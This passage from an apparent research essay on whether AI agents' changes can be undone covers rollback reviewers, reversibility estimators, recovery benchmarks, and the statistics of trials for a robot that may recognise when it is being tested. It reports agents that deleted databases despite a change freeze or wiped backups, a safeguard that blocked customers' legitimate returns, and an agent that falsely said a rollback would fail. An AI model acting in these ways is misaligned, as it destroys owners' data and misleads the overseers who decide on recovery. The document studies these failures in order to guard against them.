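| What triggers a review | Tasks completed | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task |
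|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's requests only | 73.43% | 3.68 | 0.86 |
| Fixed schedule only | 74.54% | 6.05 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive schedule only | 72.32% | 6.13 | 0.54 |
| Requests and fixed schedule | 69.00% | 7.79 | 1.17 |
| Requests and adaptive schedule | 76.75% | 7.08 | 0.92 |

When only the agent could trigger a review, fewer than one review in four led to a rollback, so the reviewer was not simply approving every request. The full design completed the most tasks, about three percentage points more than requests alone. But combining requests with a fixed schedule did worse than either alone, so these results don't show that more outside review is always better.

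The experiment measures task success rather than protection of other people. The reviewer's instructions are to order a rollback when returning to an earlier state would unblock the goal, and otherwise to continue. A reviewer following them would leave a cart in a doorway that the robot doesn't need for its task. Yu and colleagues used the same language model for the agent and the reviewer so that a stronger reviewer couldn't explain the gains, but the two may therefore share blind spots. Saved checkpoints also make every approved rollback easy to carry out, whereas in a hospital someone would still need to move the cart.

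Separating the roles would be more useful if the reviewer represented the people affected and could find out what the agent leaves out. Han and Boyle suggest dividing the reviewer's powers as well, since stopping an activity usually needs less evidence than restarting it. They propose that authorised people could impose a limited restriction immediately and have it reviewed afterwards, but would need new evidence and independent approval to lift it. A nurse could then ban the robot from parking in a doorway as soon as she found a cart there, and the robot could not lift the ban by reporting that the doorway was no longer needed.

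## Testing whether a change will be undone

Before a hospital relies on its robot to clear doorways, it needs to estimate effective reversibility, which is how often someone reverses a change when people need it reversed. Most existing tests measure something easier, such as whether an inverse action exists or whether a specially trained policy can restore the earlier state. A robot that could clear the doorway but never does would pass many of these tests.

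### Searching for an inverse before acting

The test that requires the least work happens before the agent acts. POLAR, the system Kang and colleagues built to block tool calls that lack a good enough inverse, relies on a list that a person writes for each kind of work. The list pairs each tool that changes something with whatever would reverse it, and scores the pair. An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on the writer's confidence in it, and one that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less. An inverse that works only under some condition scores 0 unless the condition currently holds. A call with a permanent effect or an effect on outsiders also scores 0.

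Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, the agents earned more reward with POLAR than without a safeguard. At the airline, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. At the shop, five of the six did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may be entitled to.

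The search for an inverse may not have produced the gains. In a follow-up with one model at the airline, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's list contains none, so POLAR refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over cautious refusal, and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

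For the parked cart, the list would presumably give the three clearing moves as an exact inverse, so POLAR would let the robot park even if it would never make those moves.

People also find it hard to judge whether someone could undo an action. When a coauthor reviewed Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry of tools, 75 of the 148 new ratings (50.7%) matched the draft. The coauthor rated the tool as harder to reverse in another 67 cases and as easier in six. Of the 68 ratings for tools that the draft classed as having either no effect or an irreversible one, 58 matched, compared with only 17 of the 80 for tools in the three classes in between. Recovery for tools in those three classes depends on circumstances, such as who can carry it out and whether outsiders have already seen the change.

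The 50.7% figure suggests that a label such as "restorable" needs a practical test before anyone relies on it. The figure doesn't measure accuracy or agreement between independent judges, because the reviewer mostly approved an AI's suggestions.

### Learning from how agents behave

An estimator can also learn from records of what agents have done. Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to predict which of two shuffled states from a recorded run came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, the network learns to predict their order with high confidence, which the researchers treat as a sign of irreversibility.

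Write ψ_π(s′,s) for the probability that state s comes after state s′ when both occur in a run under policy π. The *empirical reversibility* of an action a in state s is the average of this probability over the states s′ that the action may lead to:

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]$$

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this is at least half the policy-dependent reversibility φ_π:

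$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\varphi_\pi(s,a)$$

An empirical reversibility of 0.1 therefore means that the old state returns at most 20% of the time. A robot that repeatedly parked and cleared the cart would score about 0.5, and at that score the theorem is consistent with any probability of return from 0 to 1. The theorem can be used with a low score to show that a robot leaves its carts where they are, but not to show that a robot clears them often enough.

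Grinsztajn and colleagues consider the influence of the agent's habits a flaw. If an agent always happens to visit one place before another, the network may wrongly label the move between them as irreversible. They assume that the agent is still learning and has an incentive to vary its actions, which reduces this risk.

They also prove a bound for agents that choose every action with at least some small probability ρ. If such an agent can reverse an action with certainty within K steps, the action's empirical reversibility is at least ρᴷ/2. For a robot that has five possible actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, ρ is 0.02, and the bound for a change it can reverse within four steps is 0.00000008. Only a score below that would prove that the robot can't reverse the change in time. So in practice, a low score doesn't show whether the robot is unable to clear the doorway or could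 clear it but won't.

This sensitivity to habits is useful to the hospital. If the records show that the doorway is always clear before the robot parks there and never clear afterwards, the low score correctly predicts that this robot will leave the doorway blocked. The hospital should therefore train the estimator on records of the trained policy it will actually use. Data from a robot that moves at random, which Grinsztajn and colleagues used in some experiments, would include times when the robot cleared the doorway by accident, which the trained robot would never do.

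Their estimator worked well for avoiding irreversible actions. In Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, one whose only reward was a penalty for hard-to-reverse steps learned to balance the pole for the maximum of 200 steps. In a version with a limit of 50,000 steps, a random policy with a filter that rejected hard-to-reverse actions far outlasted two trained agents, whose best scores were 1,152 and 2,801. On a board with grass that is ruined if the agent walks on it, the filter kept an agent off the grass throughout training. An agent with the penalty also learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles. None of these tasks required an agent to go back and repair something.

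The method also depends on which states it compares. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that an object out of a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, and so does an object resting safely on a table. The order of two identical views carries no information, so the network can't distinguish the object the robot has lost for good from the one that is safe. Two successive pictures of a cart in a doorway would be just as uninformative, so the hospital would have to compare the blocked doorway with the clear one.

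*Learning to Undo* uses a simpler method, which is to count. After each action, the algorithm checks whether the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps, and records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it doesn't. It then updates a running average for that state and action:

$$\Phi\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,\Phi+\alpha\,y$$

This directly estimates policy-dependent reversibility with a deadline. The average adjusts gradually when behaviour changes. With α = 0.01, the value in the paper's main experiments, if a robot that had always cleared the doorway stopped doing so, the estimate would fall below 8/9 only after the robot had left 12 carts there.

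The count includes returns that are not recoveries. In Cliff Walking, one of the two test environments, an agent walks beside a cliff, and falling loses it 100 points and returns it to the start. The nearest square above the cliff is two moves from the start, so with K = 2 the algorithm can count a fall from that square as reversed. A count for the doorway would have to include only occasions when staff needed it clear, and account for any losses.

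In the other environment, Taxi, an agent drives a passenger to a destination and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The table gives averages per episode. "Estimator alone" means the agent receives a penalty for actions with a low Φ but has no rollback.

| | Ordinary learning | Full system | Estimator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking: falls | 2.21 | 0.004 | 2.38 |
| Cliff Walking: reward | −400 | −180 | −428 |
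| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 0.07 | 111.8 |
| Taxi: reward | −1,653 | −567 | −1,686 |

In the full system, when an action looks bad enough, the algorithm puts the agent back in its previous state. The agent neither chooses nor performs the reversal, and a hospital has no algorithm that can put a cart back where it was. In Taxi the algorithm did this 111.5 times per episode, about as often as the ordinary agent took illegal actions, so the agent probably kept trying illegal actions and the algorithm kept cancelling them.

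### Attempting the reversal

The most direct evidence comes from trying to undo a change. In 2017, *Leave no Trace* did this with a reset policy that was rewarded only for returning to the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues treated a state as irreversible if the reset policy failed to return after a set number of attempts, at which point someone had to reset the environment by hand. They acknowledge that repeated failure doesn't prove a state is irreversible, because a better policy might succeed. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a puck, their agent eventually earned as much reward as an ordinary one, but needed half as many manual resets.

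In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), an outside supervisor decides whether the agent is stuck. The agent learns to predict that judgement and asks for help when it expects to be stuck. If the agent can't recover from one state, it can't recover from any later state until someone intervenes. The supervisor can therefore find where the agent got stuck by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A record of 10,000 steps takes about 14 checks. In difficult manipulation tasks, the agent needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training.

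This shortcut works when a robot is unable to undo a change, but not when it is able to and doesn't. A robot that leaves a doorway blocked at noon may clear it at three, when its route leads that way, so anyone testing whether it will clear the doorway has to check each occasion separately.

In a simulator, a tester can try many reversals from the same point. *REVERSAL-BENCH* saves the complete state, runs recovery routines designed for the task, records whether any succeeds, and restores the saved state. Its results are a reason not to trust a trained reset policy, because the methods from *Leave no Trace* and *Learning to Undo* both got stuck more often as the researchers enlarged a trap on the route to a goal.

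Accurate prediction didn't guarantee recovery either. In the hardest version of a task with a cube sliding towards a table edge, the safety system scored 0.976 at predicting falls, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cube still ended up out of reach in 95% of runs, with or without the system, because the arm couldn't get in front of it.

The benchmark would class the blocked doorway as recoverable, since one of its recovery routines would move the cart. But a tester could apply the same save-and-restore method to the robot's own policy. The tester would save the state just after the robot parks, simulate a staff member who needs the doorway, let the robot carry on, and record whether it comes back. By repeating this many times, the tester could estimate effective reversibility, to the extent that the simulated hospital resembles the real one.

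Waghmare and Sufi carried out reversals on real software. The table shows some of their results for Git and the database system SQLite.

| What happened | Attempted undo | Did the earlier state return? | Did later work survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent committed a change in Git | Documented reset | yes | there was none |
| Agent committed a change, then a colleague committed another | Reset by one commit | no, the agent's commit stayed | no, the colleague's commit left the branch |
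| Agent created a table | Delete the table | yes | there was none |
| Agent created a table with automatic numbering | Delete the table | no, an empty internal table remained | there was none |
| Agent changed a row | Database's rollback command | no, the change was already final | there was none |
| Agent changed a row | Write back the saved value | yes | there was none |
| Agent changed a row, then a colleague changed another | Write back the saved value | yes, for the agent's row | yes |
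| Agent changed a row, then a colleague changed the same row | Write back the saved value if nobody has changed the row since | no, the undo stopped | yes |

When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. A test that checked only whether the command ran would have counted this as a success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should check separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

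Recovery also depended on software that the agent doesn't control. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor didn't come back in any of the three browsers.

In all these experiments, the researchers' own scripts determined when to undo something and ran the commands. The results show what people can recover if they try, but not whether an agent would try.

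### What agents tell people about recovery

People deciding whether to reverse a change often rely on the agent's account of it. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, after he ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion affected data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work.

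That was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had also told him that there were no automatic backups, although there was one. The Stack notes that Replit's own introductory guide said a rollback would include database changes. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known its recovery options.

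Whether Lemkin recovered his data depended less on why the agent gave the wrong answer than on whether he believed it. The deletion was easy to reverse, but the data would have stayed lost if he had given up. An agent can therefore make a reversible change permanent by giving the wrong answer to the person who decides whether to undo it, even if the agent hides nothing and doesn't resist correction.

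The deletions that people reported in 2026 say more about backups than about false statements:

- Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes how Anthropic's Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. He recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.
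- Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' forum, describes an agent that found an access key, deleted the database of the startup PocketOS, and then deleted the backups too.
- Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a working database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.
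- Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a developer's home directory while trying to undo an earlier error.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent in the Baude case admitted what it had done, as did the agent in Antipov's account. From an honest admission, the owner learns that files are missing but not whether they can be recovered. The wiped home directory shows that testers should also check whether an attempt to undo damage has caused more. The press favours spectacular failures, so these cases can't show how often agents misjudge recovery. They do show that a hospital shouldn't accept an agent's word on whether a change is permanent or whether the agent has repaired the damage.

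### A trial for an agent that controls the undo

Suppose the robot decides whether to clear a doorway, and the hospital wants evidence that the robot clears it when staff need it cleared. In the earlier example, blocking the doorway was worthwhile only if the robot cleared it more than 8/9 of the time.

The hospital first writes down what counts as a clear doorway, how long the robot has to clear one, and how much the work may cost. It also stops training the robot, since a new policy may behave differently and would need a new trial. An outside team records where the robot leaves carts, using cameras or patrols instead of the robot's reports.

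The team then picks carts and times at random and requests reversal without warning, through the channel staff normally use. Random selection keeps the testers from favouring easy cases and the robot from preparing. The team should make these requests when the robot would lose reward by clearing the doorway, for example when it is far away and halfway through a delivery. A robot standing idle beside its cart might clear the doorway only because it loses almost nothing by doing so.

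This measures how the robot responds to requests. To estimate effective reversibility as a whole, the team would have to give people a reason to use the doorway and leave it to ordinary staff to notice and report the cart.

At the deadline, someone who hasn't seen the robot's report inspects the doorway. They check that a bed could get through, that the robot hasn't moved anything staff put there later, and that the cart isn't now blocking another door. If the robot misses the deadline or loses its connection, the trial counts as a failure, because excluding such trials would leave only those in which everything else went well.

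Published descriptions of AI agents contain little about this kind of check. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers and technical documents about agents. Logs or other records of monitoring were clearly visible in 37, but only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent, and only two described recovery. Developers may have unpublished controls, so these counts show how little outsiders can verify but don't establish how many agents lack a way to recover.

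### How many trials

If the robot's true rate were exactly 8/9, it would succeed in n independent trials in a row with probability (8/9)ⁿ. The hospital needs this to be at most 5%:

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(8/9)}\approx 25.4$$

So 26 successes without a failure support a rate above 8/9 at 95% confidence. More exactly, they support a rate of at least 89.1%.

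A good robot could easily fail this test. One that clears the doorway 95% of the time would get through 26 trials without a failure only about a quarter of the time. The hospital can allow for this by planning a longer trial:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 95% robot passes | Chance that a 99% robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26% | 77% |
| 1 | 41 | 39% | 94% |
| 2 | 55 | 48% | 98% |

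The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 26 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 41, a bad robot gets two chances to pass and the confidence falls below 95%.

The number of successful trials needed also rises with the possible loss from a failure. When the possible loss was 3 instead of 10, the threshold was 50%, and five successes in a row would be enough. When it was 100, the threshold was about 99%, and the hospital would need 296 in a row.

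These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the team runs all 26 over five days, and the robot's behaviour each day depends entirely on that day's workload, the hospital has five independent observations. Five successes support a rate of only about 55%. The team should spread its calls over different days, corridors and workloads, and over several robots if the hospital has them.

The trials must also resemble the situations in which undoing the change matters. If the hospital mainly needs the doorway during evacuations, it should run a separate set of trials under evacuation conditions.

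### When the agent recognises a trial

An agent that can tell a trial from a real need may behave differently in each. A staged request might come from an unfamiliar member of staff, or concern a ward where no patient is waiting. Suppose the robot recognises a share d of the trials and always clears the doorway in those, but clears it at a rate u when it believes the need is real. The success rate the team expects to see is then

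$$d+(1-d)\,u$$

If the robot recognises half the trials, 26 successes in a row support a rate of only about 78% for real needs. If it recognises 90%, they are consistent with a robot that never clears a doorway for anyone outside the trial. The hospital can compensate with more trials, but the number rises quickly:

| Share of trials the robot recognises | Successes in a row needed to support u above 8/9 |
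|---|---|
| none | 26 |
| 50% | 53 |
| 80% | 134 |
| 90% | 269 |
| all | no number is enough |

The hospital can use this table only if it knows d, or at least an upper limit on it. Two incidents from 2026 suggest that agents can be badly wrong about what is a test. In Antipov's report, a model mistook a real database for a test one. Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code was told to change only a test copy but deleted about 48,000 real files, because a link between folders led it to misjudge where the copy ended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats this account as an allegation.

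Neither case shows a model behaving well because it recognised an evaluation, since a test database is not a test of the agent. But both suggest that an agent may take less care with things it believes are only test material. A trial could therefore make the robot look less reliable than it is, as well as more reliable. Unless someone measures how this robot responds to staged requests, 26 clean results support the 8/9 rate only for occasions that look like the trial to the robot.

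The hospital could measure the difference by inspecting real requests as well as staged ones. Suppose the robot succeeds in all 26 staged cases but in only 20 of 26 real ones. If it were equally likely to fail at either kind of request, all six failures would be among the real ones only about 1% of the time. The hospital should then disregard the staged results, whether the robot recognised the staged requests or they were just easier.

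Better still, the team could replace staged requests with a random sample of real needs, inspected after each deadline. The robot would then have no artificial request to recognise, but it also mustn't be able to tell which cases the team will inspect. Real people would suffer the failures, though someone could stand by to clear the doorway once the deadline had passed. This would work for everyday deliveries, but a hospital with one evacuation a year would need 26 years to collect 26 results. For emergencies it would have to rely on drills, which may be especially easy for a robot to recognise.
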